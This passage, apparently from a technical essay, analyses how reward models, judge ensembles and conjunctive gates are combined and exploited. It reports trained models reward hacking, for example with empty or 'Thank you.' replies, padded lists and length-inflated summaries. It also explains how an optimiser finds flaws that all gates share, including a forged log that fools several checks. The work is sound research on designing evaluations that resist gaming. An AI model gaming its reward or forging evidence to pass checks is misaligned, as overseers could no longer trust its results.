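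That striking difference is between the minimum and a sum, not an average. A sum can grow without limit as a solution gets longer, while the minimum stays within the range of a single score, which Cheng and colleagues give as one reason for the min-form's stability. They did not test an average over the steps, which would stay within the same range. The steps were also all scored by the same reward model, unlike gates that test separate requirements.

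The min-form also failed before long. At about step 270, rewards rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you." or with nothing at all. The reward model gave these replies high scores because it processes text from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything follows. This happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone.

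Taking the minimum removes the reward for adding easy steps, but it can reward stopping early, because an answer with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. In the invented solution, stopping after step 2 would raise the lowest score from −0.5 to 0.7. A promotion program that took the minimum over only the tests that ran would have the same weakness, so a missing result should count against the candidate, as it does in the ProofAgent Index.

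Cheng and colleagues largely solved the problem by adding verified answers for 800 of their 8,000 training problems. On those problems, the model earned an extra point if its final answer matched the known one, which an empty reply never did. The 800 problems were chosen at random, so the model presumably could not tell where an empty reply would forfeit the point. Training remained stable, and the average benchmark score rose to 53.3, the best in the study for that model. The sum-form, however, collapsed at step 25 with or without the verified answers. The rule for combining step scores therefore mattered, and so did having a check that an empty reply could not pass.

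Even with this mixture, training collapsed at step 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards for another model. The model had started to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the correct answer, and neither the answer check nor the process reward model penalised them.

### Essential criteria first

Several developers have built the two-stage idea into the reward, so that optional qualities count only once the essential ones are in place. The simplest version has two rewards, one easy to earn and one hard. According to *GDPO* (2026), a model often concentrates on the much easier reward whatever the weights. The remedy is to give the easy reward only when the hard one has reached a threshold. This produced better results on the priority goal than giving that goal a larger weight, which is consistent with the failure of reweighting in the clinical study.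 Changes to the weights also had more of the intended effect once the condition was in place.

In this version, a model that falls short of the threshold loses the easy reward but still earns more for each improvement on the hard goal, so it always has something to learn from. Under a veto that cancels the entire reward, the model would earn nothing for improvements that still left it below the threshold.

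*V-Rubrics* (2026), a paper on training models to answer questions about images, uses the stronger kind of veto. A response earns weighted partial credit for meeting criteria that describe good features, but a confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels both that credit and the credit for the final answer.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, also train on images and label each criterion essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more score below 1. An answer can therefore keep its reward with one essential criterion at 0.7, but not with two. They kept only questions where at least one of eight trial answers earned no credit on an essential criterion, to avoid questions from which the model could learn little. This cut one collection from 38,870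 questions to 9,551.

On 15 benchmarks, their models averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 after training on three different collections, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. These gains are modest and reflect the whole method, which also includes better checking of individual criteria and rescaling of their scores. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of vetoes alone, because a reward based only on the final answer is itself a single hard gate that no other score can offset.

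Yu and colleagues also tested how easily their scoring model could be fooled by answers designed to earn undeserved credit. It wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% without the programs that check extracted values against the known answers. Even a modest difference matters because training tends to reinforce whatever gets past a check.

### Credit whose condition has failed

Some criteria make sense only if another one is met. Good use of evidence deserves little credit if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "false credit propagation" to mean counting a reward or penalty when the condition for it is absent. They map these dependencies for each rubric and reduce the credit for any criterion whose prerequisite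 probably fails.

With one prerequisite, a criterion's score p becomes

p × (q + (1 − q)λ),

where q is the estimated probability that the prerequisite holds, and λ is the share of credit that survives if it does not. They set λ at 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether the criterion applies at all. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.4 for accuracy, a strong prerequisite. The plain sum counts the full 0.9, this rule counts 0.47, and a hard gate that treats accuracy as failed counts nothing.

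Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule and compared their average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. They also measured how much credit remained when both a criterion and its prerequisite passed.

| Rule | Qwen model | Llama model | Legitimate credit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 | 100% |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 | 19% |
| Gradual reduction | 72.6 | 73.9 | 27% |

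The hard gate did worse than the plain sum with both models, which seems to contradict the clinical study. This may be because the hard gate removed about four fifths of the credit that answers had legitimately earned. The gap between the two gated rules was wider on a smaller set of cases that people had labelled, where the hard gate kept 23% of legitimate credit and the gradual rule kept 65%.

It may also matter whether the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion. Lv and colleagues applied their gate to separate verdicts, so one mistaken failure could cancel credit earned on other criteria. In the clinical study, the judge read each group as a whole and returned one verdict. If a judge wrongly fails a criterion 5% of the time, a rule that requires a pass on eight independent verdicts will fail about a third of perfectly good answers. Errors need not accumulate this way when the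 judge makes one decision about all eight.

The gradual rule also needs an accurate map of the dependencies. When Lv and colleagues rearranged the dependencies at random, the Qwen model scored 55.8 on the medical benchmark, compared with 56.7 under the plain sum and 62.9 with the correct map. Writing the conditions into the text of the criteria and then summing as usual raised the average for the two models from 66.5 to 70.2. That was over half of the gain from the full method, which reached 73.3. A designer who has to keep a weighted sum can at least reword "cites evidence" as "cites evidence that supports a correct claim".

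### How strongly to gate

Lv and colleagues found that a stronger reduction than their default removed a little more false credit but lowered the benchmark scores. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern with a different kind of gate in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a high-scoring answer was genuine, then multiplied the reward by that probability raised to a power γ, so a higher γ makes the gate more severe.

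Raising γ from zero at first reduced reward hacking and improved answer quality. The best setting was 2 in two of the tests and 3 in the test with coding tasks, where hacking was most severe. Above those values, hacking kept falling, but the gate suppressed more and more honest answers.

Arithmetic explains much of this. When γ is 2, an honest answer with an estimated probability of 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and a hack with a probability of 0.2 keeps 4%. Raising γ to 10 removes the hack's remaining 4% but leaves the honest answer with only 35%. At the best settings, Beigi and colleagues found that genuine answers kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%. The gate could be imperfect and leave exploits some reward, as long as honest improvement earned much more than gaming.

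### Evidence on the minimum itself

None of these experiments trained a model on the running example's rule, which takes the lowest of several graded scores from separate gates. The closest are the all-or-nothing rewards, which take the minimum of yes-or-no verdicts. In *AdvancedIF*, where the final test used the same strict rule, an all-or-nothing reward clearly beat the fraction of criteria met. In the clinical study, it also beat the sum but was no better than partial credit or an overall mark. Cheng and colleagues found that a minimum over steps delayed reward hacking about tenfold compared with a sum, but did not prevent it.

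The evidence against adding up scores for many separate criteria is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using the minimum score. Even the evidence against adding comes mostly from small models and rubrics with dozens of overlapping items. A promotion program with four well-chosen gates offers far fewer easy points, though a strong optimiser may find the ones that exist.

The drawbacks of strict rules in these studies also arise mainly in training. A model that earns zero for every attempt cannot learn which attempts were better, but a rejected candidate does not need to learn anything from a promotion decision. A developer can therefore train with grouped or partial credit and apply hard gates only to the finished candidates. This division works less well for an agent that improves itself by trial and error, because the promotion decision is its main source of feedback. Such an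 agent needs the individual gate scores as well as the verdict, although those scores also help it find the gate that is easiest to fool.

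## When several gates share a blind spot

Both Su's bound on gaming and the argument that a weakest-link rule is hard to fool depend on multiplying small probabilities. In the earlier example, a bad candidate with an independent 10% chance of fooling each of four gates that check the same requirement fools all four only once in 10,000 attempts. But if 2% of bad candidates contain a flaw that none of the gates can detect, at least 2% get through, 200 times as many.

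Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a formula for this case. Let π be the share of attempts that hit the common flaw, and let a be the chance of fooling each gate, independently, on the remaining attempts. The chance of fooling all m gates is then

π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

In the table, π is 2% and a is 8.2%, so the overall chance of fooling any one gate is still 10%.

| Number of gates | All fooled, independent errors | All fooled, with a shared flaw |
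|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 2.000% |

A second gate helps a great deal, but after the third, more gates of the same kind achieve almost nothing.

The usual check for this problem is the correlation between pairs of gates. It is only 0.18 here, but a low value does not rule the problem out. Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more gates all fail together. Suppose three gates each have a 10% error rate, with all three erring together on 1% of attempts and each erring alone on another 9%. Every pair is then uncorrelated, yet all three fail together ten times as often as independent gates would.

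Real judges do make mistakes on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Disagreement among the annotators explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

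### How search finds the shared flaw

These rates are per attempt, and an optimiser makes many attempts. If it tries 100 bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes all four gates is 1% if the gates' errors are independent and 87% if they share the flaw. In the second case, the flaw accounts for 99.8% of false promotions, so a search that builds on its past successes will soon concentrate on exploiting it.

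Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which flaws training exploits first. They taught a small model to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer at different rates, then trained it on mathematics problems with a judge model as the only source of reward. For each kind of answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 33 runs. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest product in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

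Each run used one judge, but the reasoning extends to several gates. Under the minimum, a trick succeeds only if every gate accepts it. If the gates' errors are independent, a trick that fools one gate 90% of the time and three others 10% of the time passes all four on 0.09% of attempts, while one that fools each gate 60% of the time passes on 13%. The minimum removes most of the reward for tricks that work on one gate, but not for tricks that work on all of them.

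Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on problems that the model rarely solved honestly. On those problems, a trick that passed was often the only one of several attempts to earn a reward. A rule strict enough to reject most honest attempts could create similar conditions.

### Ensembles of reward models

Much of the evidence on combining judges comes from ensembles of reward models, in which several models score the same quality. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining five models. Mean optimisation averages their rewards, and worst-case optimisation takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

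R = mean − λ × variance.

With λ at 0.5, the honest candidate in the running example would score 0.747 and the gamed one 0.691. A candidate that gamed all four gates equally well would receive no penalty.

The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment, so that they could detect when the reward became misleading. This model compared pairs of responses, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on the results. In one version of the experiment, they reversed a quarter of the results to imitate disagreement among people. The five models in an ensemble shared a pretrained base and the same training data, and differed only in the random seed.

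The first experiments used best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The ensembles' final scores from the stand-in were about 30% above the average single model's with clean labels and up to about 75% above it with noisy ones. With noisy labels, choosing from more responses by their mean score eventually lowered the stand-in's score, but the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules avoided this decline. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which did reduce performance.

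The minimum clearly succeeded here, although all five scores measured the same thing. The stand-in for real quality was also a reward model and had supplied the training labels, so any flaw it shared with the ensemble would have counted as real quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human-labelled data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, then fine-tuned each model five times for each task. This let them compare ensembles of five separately pretrained models with ensembles of five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model.

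In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared summaries chosen by best-of-N selection with the original model's summaries. It rated the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with five fine-tuned copies and 90% with five separately pretrained models. Both ensembles used the mean score. The minimum was slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models on this task but worse overall, and most differences between the rules were small.

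Different pretraining helped because it made the reward models' errors less alike. The models were all about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed on responses that scored unusually well. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same responses, while models with different pretraining gave those responses lower scores.

Even so, training against the separately pretrained ensemble produced five kinds of reward hack. About half of the answers trained for helpfulness were lists, compared with 8% of the responses in the human preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes, so taking the minimum would not have helped. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble estimates uncertainty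 usefully near the boundary between good and bad responses in its training data. Far from those data, all its members can extrapolate wrongly in the same way, and optimisation pushes responses in that direction.

### Work since 2023

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one network three separate output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. This worked about as well as three separate reward models and took less memory and training time. But all three scores come from the same internal representation of the text, so anything missing from that representation is missing from all of them. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate sets of small added parameters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with only separate output layers.

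*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst-case idea to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a reward model. Several copies of the model are trained on separate parts of the data, and each response is then weighted by the lowest adjusted probability that any copy gives it. This improved on standard DPO for models with 7 billion to 34 billion parameters. Training on separate data makes the copies' sampling errors more independent, but a bias shared by all the annotators would still appear in every part of the data.

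Adding members to an ensemble does not remove a bias they all share. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved that as the number of averaged reward models grows, the trained model approaches the one that the scoring they have in common would produce. If that common scoring is correct on average, the ensemble removes the reward hacking; otherwise, the trained model converges on the shared error.

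Gates can share a blind spot even when they use models from different families. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model using the average verdict of four models from different families, including the model itself, as the reward. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising.

Judges can also share unjustified doubts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When one strict judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The judges were especially doubtful about capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. Two models trained on the majority vote of five judges then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had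 known before. Taking the minimum would be at least as strict as the majority vote, because it rejects an answer if any one judge does.

### Shared and judge-specific error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what averaging can and cannot remove. In the simplest case, judge j's score for a candidate is

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the true quality, c is an error that all the judges share on that candidate and uⱼ is judge j's own error. With J judges, the variance of the average's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J. More judges reduce only the second term.

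If any two judges' errors have an average correlation of r, then J judges are as precise as

J/(1 + (J − 1)r)

independent ones. In Kohli's panel, J was 9 and r was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective judges. No number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three families were worth about 1.5.

They then ask how far a search can exploit the remaining error. If a search draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score, that score is expected to overstate its quality by at most

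√(2v ln K),

where v is the variance of the average's error if errors are normally distributed. Four judges with a standard deviation of 0.1 each and a correlation of 0.5 have an average whose error has a standard deviation of 0.079. The limit is then 0.17 for 10 candidates, 0.24 for 100 and 0.34 for 10,000.

This growth is slow only if very large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that all candidates are equally good and the only error comes from a flaw the gates share, which 2% of candidates hit and which adds 0.5 to their score. The standard deviation is then 0.07, slightly lower than before, and the formula gives 0.21 for 100 candidates. But there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 hits the flaw, in which case the top score overstates quality by 0.5. Afrin and Shihab accept that variance alone does not guarantee their bound.

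They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose four judges all score an answer 0.9. The answer may deserve 0.9, or it may deserve 0.4 and all four judges scored it 0.5 too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two. Disagreement between judges reveals only their separate errors, which averaging already reduces. To detect the shared error, a designer needs outside evidence of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

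### What carries over to the minimum

Most of this analysis covers averages with fixed weights, whereas under the minimum, the gate that decides the score can change from one candidate to the next. But if all the gates measure the same quality, the lowest score is q + c + the lowest uⱼ, so the shared error c still has its full effect. The proof that scores cannot reveal shared error also applies to the minimum, because it does not depend on how the scores are combined.

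The limit on overstatement also carries over to the minimum, because the lowest score is never higher than the average. Part of this protection is just the minimum's downward bias. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much true quality the search loses by choosing the wrong candidate. That bound does not carry over in the same form, because a search that uses the minimum can pass over an excellent candidate with one low score.

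The effective number of judges measures the precision of an average, so it does not apply to the minimum. How much protection the minimum gives depends on how often all the gates are fooled at once, and the correlations between gates are not enough to determine that.

Afrin and Shihab also compared the minimum and the mean directly, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The minimum selected a correct answer 10.8% of the time and the mean 10.0%, a difference well within noise. The test was weak because most of the problems had no correct answer among the 32.

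Gates for separate requirements can depend on the same evidence, even though they don't share a single true quality q. If the gates for correctness, security and cost all read a log that the agent writes, one forged log can inflate all three scores.

### Gates that fail in different ways

A gate whose errors are unrelated to those of the other gates can be valuable even if it is not very accurate. In the opening example, a bad candidate passes all four gates 2.004% of the time. Adding a fifth gate of the same kind lowers this to 2.0004%. Adding instead a different kind of gate that misses half of all bad candidates, with or without the shared flaw, lowers it to 1.002%.

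The new gate does this only if it has a veto, as it does under the minimum. In an equally weighted average with a threshold of 0.70, perfect scores from the four gates that share the blind spot would outweigh a zero from the new gate. The minimum is therefore most useful when at least one gate works differently from the rest.

The most promising way to make gates differ is to have them evaluate the candidate by different methods. One gate might run the code, another might have a judge model read it, and a third might measure its cost from outside the agent's environment. Exact checks are especially useful because persuasive wording doesn't affect them. In the PURE experiments, using verified answers to a tenth of the problems largely stopped near-empty replies from being rewarded. However, an exact check must use evidence that the candidate cannot alter, and it catches only the faults it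 tests for. In four of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a fixed rule rejected one known kind of worthless answer, and each time the model learned to exploit another kind.

Reference data can correct a judge's blind spot without replacing the judge. Yue and Vance used the same judge model with and without the correct answers. Without the answers, the judge's default setting accepted so many wrong responses that the two trained models learned to answer everything. A strict setting made them refuse 82% and 98% of the questions about former-state capitals they knew. When the judge could see the correct answers, the models refused none of those questions and earned more true reward than under either setting without the answers.

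For open-ended work, good reference data are harder to find. If a designer compares every judge with one stronger judge, the stronger judge's random errors look like an error that all the others share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two references with unrelated errors, ideally an exact check and a separate judge. They tried two reference models from different families. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must have been a poor guide to quality on those prompts.

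A more direct test is to run all the gates on candidates already known to be bad and count how many pass every one. These candidates should come from an optimiser working against the gates, because ordinary failures may not contain the flaws it finds. If a shared flaw lets 2% of bad candidates through, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Confirming the 0.01% rate expected if the gates were independent would take about 30,000 bad candidates, with none passing every gate.

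## How many good candidates are refused

If ten gates each wrongly fail one good candidate in twenty, and each has a veto, together they refuse about four good candidates in ten, provided their errors are independent. The minimum score tends to be too low for the same reason.

### How small errors add up

Suppose good candidates pass gate i with probability pᵢ, and the gates err independently. A good candidate passes all n gates with probability p₁p₂…pₙ, so the false-rejection rate of a conjunctive rule is

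F = 1 − p₁p₂…pₙ.

| Good candidates each gate fails | 5 gates | 10 gates | 20 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 87.8% |

To keep the total at 5% with ten gates, a designer needs gates that each fail only about 0.5% of good candidates.

A gate's error rate also depends on how far the candidate is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.70 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a gate fails 5% of candidates whose true score is 0.86. It fails 31% of those at 0.75, which is why four gates refused 77% of them in the earlier example. Ten gates would refuse 97.5%. A candidate needs a true score of about 0.85 on each of ten gates to have an even chance of passing them all, which is much stricter than the stated 0.70.

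Errors are often positively correlated, for instance when an overloaded test machine lowers several scores at once. The failures then fall on the same candidates, so fewer good ones are refused in total. The next table assumes that errors are normally distributed and that each gate fails 5% of good candidates.

| Correlation between errors | 5 gates | 10 gates | 20 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
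| 0.5 | 17% | 25% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The share of good candidates refused is at least the share refused by the worst single gate, and adding another gate with a veto cannot reduce it. Making the gates more alike is a poor way to lower this share, because gates that refuse the same good candidates may also accept the same bad ones.

### Medical examinations in Heidelberg

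Universities have long used conjunctive rules, and researchers have estimated how often these rules produce wrong decisions. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) examines the results of 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written examinations and a practical one. Each examination had a reliability above 0.75, so over three quarters of the variation in its scores reflected real differences between students. Seven students failed at least one examination.

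Nobody can observe a student's true ability, so the researchers inferred its distribution from the scores and their reliability. According to their model, about 232 of every 10,000 such students would be unqualified in at least one subject. The table gives the expected errors per 10,000 students.

| | One attempt | Up to two retakes per examination |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified students who fail | 340 | 22 |
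| Unqualified students who pass | 40 | 124 |

If students get one attempt, 3.5% of qualified students fail, although no single examination wrongly fails more than 2% of them. Because unqualified students are so rare, only 36% of the students who fail are unqualified.

Möltner and colleagues summarise the accuracy of the decisions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₐ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

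Here Pₐ is the share of correct decisions, about 96.2%. Pₑ is the share that would be correct if the same number of students were passed at random, about 92.6%. Kappa is therefore 0.49, so the examinations achieve about half of the possible improvement over chance.

Möltner and colleagues attribute this low figure to the low failure rate. When few students are unqualified, most of those few are just below the pass mark, where a little luck is enough to pass, and only an extremely reliable test can identify them. The conjunctive rule is not the main reason, since even the best of the three examinations alone had only a slightly higher kappa.

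Retakes nearly eliminate wrongful failures, but they let over half of the unqualified students through. This calculation assumes that students learn nothing between attempts, which is unrealistic for most students but fits better when a program retests an unchanged candidate.

### More cut-offs, more borderline cases

Each new cut-off also creates new borderline cases. In *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*, Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021) consider tests with several subscales, where a person passes by scoring no more than one standard deviation below the mean on each. They count people within 0.2 standard deviations of the pass-fail boundary as unreliably classified. This group is about 9% of people when the test has one subscale, 16% when it has two uncorrelated subscales, and 10% when the two have a correlation of 0.85.

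They also prove a theorem about many subscales and conclude that, as the number of subscales grows, almost everyone is eventually classified unreliably, however strongly the subscales are correlated (short of perfectly). With limits two standard deviations either side of the mean, they estimate that about 25% of the passing group is unreliably classified when there are four subscales. With ten subscales, the share is about half, even with a correlation of 0.9.

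The theorem overstates the problem because it defines "unreliable" differently. It counts everyone outside the largest ellipsoid that fits within the limits as unreliable. With ten uncorrelated subscales, that includes a person who is one standard deviation from the mean on every subscale, even though they are one standard deviation inside the nearest limit.

The results are still concerning under the simpler definition. With uncorrelated subscales and the original cut-off, 6% of people who pass are within 0.2 standard deviations of at least one cut-off when there is one subscale, rising to 23% with four, 48% with ten and 73% with twenty. Borderline cases peak at about 24% of everyone tested, with six subscales, because with more subscales most people clearly fail at least one. So as a designer adds gates, fewer candidates pass, and a larger share of those that do only just clear at least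 one gate.

### "And", "or" and "mean"

Researchers who study school selection often compare three rules. The "and" (conjunctive) rule requires a pass on every test, the "mean" rule requires a passing average, and the "or" rule requires a pass on at least one test. Suppose four gates each have a threshold of 0.70 and the usual noise of 0.1. A good candidate has a true score of 0.80 on every gate, and a bad one has 0.95 on three gates and 0.50 on the fourth.

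| Rule | Chance of refusing the good candidate | Chance of promoting the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| And | 50% | 2% |
| Mean | 2% | 99.7% |
| Or | 0.06% | Nearly 100% |

*Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* (McBee, Peters and Waterman, 2014) compared these rules for selecting pupils for gifted programmes, including the mixed rule that the state of Georgia requires. Less reliable and less correlated tests led to more errors, and the selection missed qualified pupils more often than it admitted unqualified ones. In the simulations in *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions* (Douglas, 2007), the mean did well in almost all conditions, while the "and" and "or" rules often gave opposite results.

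Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, gives the most detailed figures. She simulated first-year psychology students at a Dutch university, who take 8 or 12 tests graded from 1 to 10. The figures below are averages over many conditions that differ in test reliability, correlations and number of retakes.

| Requirement | Qualified students refused | Unqualified students accepted |
|---|---|---|
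| Average of at least 5.5 | 2% | 62% |
| Same, with no grade below 4 | 14% | 41% |
| Same, with no grade below 5 | 26% | 29% |
| Every grade at least 5.5 | 31% | 21% |
| Average of at least 6.5 | 5% | 44% |
| Every grade at least 6.5 | 42% | 7% |

Floors on single grades thus account for most of the false rejections, even when the floors are lower than the required average. This is another reason to put floors only on essential gates.

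However, each rule in this table has its own definition of "qualified". Under the average rule, a student is qualified if their true average is high enough, even if they know almost nothing about one subject. If every subject were essential, many of the average rule's correct acceptances would count as false promotions. The table cannot show which standard is right, because it only measures how well each rule enforces its own standard when scores are noisy.

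Yocarini also cites a 1962 result by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. Lord showed that even when candidates must truly meet every requirement, a separate cut-off on each observed score is not the best rule if the scores contain errors. Suppose one candidate scores 0.69 and 0.95 on two gates, while another scores 0.71 on both. The conjunctive rule with a threshold of 0.70 refuses the first and promotes the second. But if all true scores were equally likely beforehand, the first candidate has a 46% chance of truly reaching 0.70 on both gates, and the second has a 29% chance.

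A program could rank candidates by this probability instead. If errors are independent and have a noise level of σ, the probability is the product of Φ((sᵢ − t)/σ) over all the gates, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. High scores on other gates can make up for a near miss but not for a clear failure, so the gamed candidate's 0.10 on gate 4 would still rule it out. Faking a score can still help under this rule, since raising a borderline 0.71 to 0.95 nearly doubles the product.

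### Voting on slides

*PPTBench* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much the voting rule matters when the same judge model grades a result several times. The benchmark had coding agents rebuild 500 diagrams from scientific papers as editable slides. In three independent rounds, a judge model checked whether each slide showed the same process as the original and whether it was legible. A slide earned a score only if it passed both checks in at least two rounds.

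The researchers then recounted the votes on 2,500 slides made by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Rounds a slide must pass | Slides accepted |
|---|---|
| At least one | 1,903 |
| At least two | 1,806 |
| All three | 1,645 |

Requiring a slide to pass all three rounds refused 161, or 9%, of the slides that had passed a majority of rounds. Requiring only one pass admitted 97 slides that had failed a majority. At Astra's best setting, the average score was 77.3 out of 100 with the majority rule, 70.2 when all three passes were required and 80.6 when one was enough.

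These 161 slides are not all false rejections, because the majority of one judge's votes can be wrong. Three people also judged a separate sample of 200 slides. The judge's majority refused 15 of the 68 slides that at least two people passed (22%) and accepted 12 of the 132 that at least two people failed (9%). Some of these differences may be human error, because any two of the people agreed on only 84% to 91% of the slides.

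When Wang and colleagues repeated all three rounds on this sample, the judge's new majority vote matched its old one 96% of the time, but its majority vote matched the human majority only 86.5% of the time. Most of the judge's disagreement with people was therefore systematic, and more votes from the same judge would not remove it.

### Drug trials with several main outcomes

Drug regulators sometimes require a medicine to show a statistically significant benefit on each of several main outcomes, known as co-primary endpoints. Adding such endpoints doesn't raise the chance of approving a useless drug, because the drug has to succeed on all of them. But it does reduce the trial's power, which is its chance of success when the drug works.

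If a trial has 80% power on each endpoint and the results are independent, it has 64% power on two endpoints together, 51% on three and 41% on four. The trial loses less power when the results are correlated, just as gates falsely reject fewer candidates when their errors are correlated.

Trials usually restore power by enrolling more patients. To restore 80% power overall, a trial with two independent endpoints needs about 89% power on each, which requires roughly 31% more patients at the standard 5% significance level. A trial with four independent endpoints needs about 62% more. A developer can similarly make a gate more precise by adding test cases, as long as the new cases vary independently of the old ones.

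### Ways to refuse fewer good candidates

The following example compares several remedies using 1,000 candidates, 100 of them bad, and five gates, each with a threshold of 0.70 and independent noise of 0.1. The good candidates have a true score of 0.86 on every gate, so each gate fails 5% of them. The bad candidates have the same true score on four gates but 0.57 on the fifth, which passes 10% of them.

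| Procedure | Good refused (of 900) | Bad promoted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, each gate run once | 204 | 8 |
| Threshold lowered to 0.65 | 70 | 20 |
| Second attempt at all five gates after any failure | 46 | 16 |
| Second attempt at failed gates only, better score counts | 11 | 19 |
| Second run of failed gates only, both scores averaged | 28 | 11 |
| Two runs of every gate, averaged | 44 | 3 |
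| Human review of near misses | 37 | 11 |

Lowering the threshold is the simplest remedy and needs no extra testing, but it lets through more candidates with a moderate weakness. A candidate with a true score of 0.10 on one gate would still have almost no chance of passing. To set the thresholds, the designer chooses an acceptable overall rate of false rejection and works back to the threshold for each gate. This is a basic form of what Kroc and Olvera Astivia recommend, which is to set cut-offs jointly, taking into account the whole decision and the correlations between subscales.

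The effect of retesting depends on how the program uses the second score. If the better score counts, each gate becomes an "or" rule, as in the Heidelberg retakes, and bad candidates get a second chance to pass by luck. If the program averages the two scores, a bad candidate's lucky second score has to make up for its failed first one. Either way, rerunning only the failed gates takes about 335 extra runs, compared with 5,000 for running every gate twice. Grabovsky and Wainer (2017), in *A Guide for Setting the Cut-Scores to Minimize Weighted Classification Errors*, derive the overall error rate for both common retake policies, repeating single components and repeating the whole set.

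Running every gate twice and averaging is the only remedy in the table that reduces both errors, because it makes the gates more precise. But it reduces only random noise. A judge model biased against a correct but unusual answer may give it the same low score every time. An agent that can resubmit slightly altered versions in later rounds also gets extra attempts, whatever the retake policy.

In the last row, people decide on every candidate that fails but scores at least 0.60 on each gate, and they are right 90% of the time. They review about 215 candidates, of which 185 are good. This is a lot of work, but none of the candidates has an obvious failure. The procedure also gives a candidate that could not fool the gates a chance to fool a person. The 90% may be optimistic for changes that take hours to understand, and reviewers who see mostly good candidates may stop looking carefully.

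Möltner and colleagues suggest a version without human judgment. The first test has a high pass mark, so very few unqualified students pass it. Everyone below the mark takes a second test, with questions chosen to separate the barely qualified from the barely unqualified. They consider this hard to organise at a university, but a program can easily run a larger set of tests on borderline candidates only.

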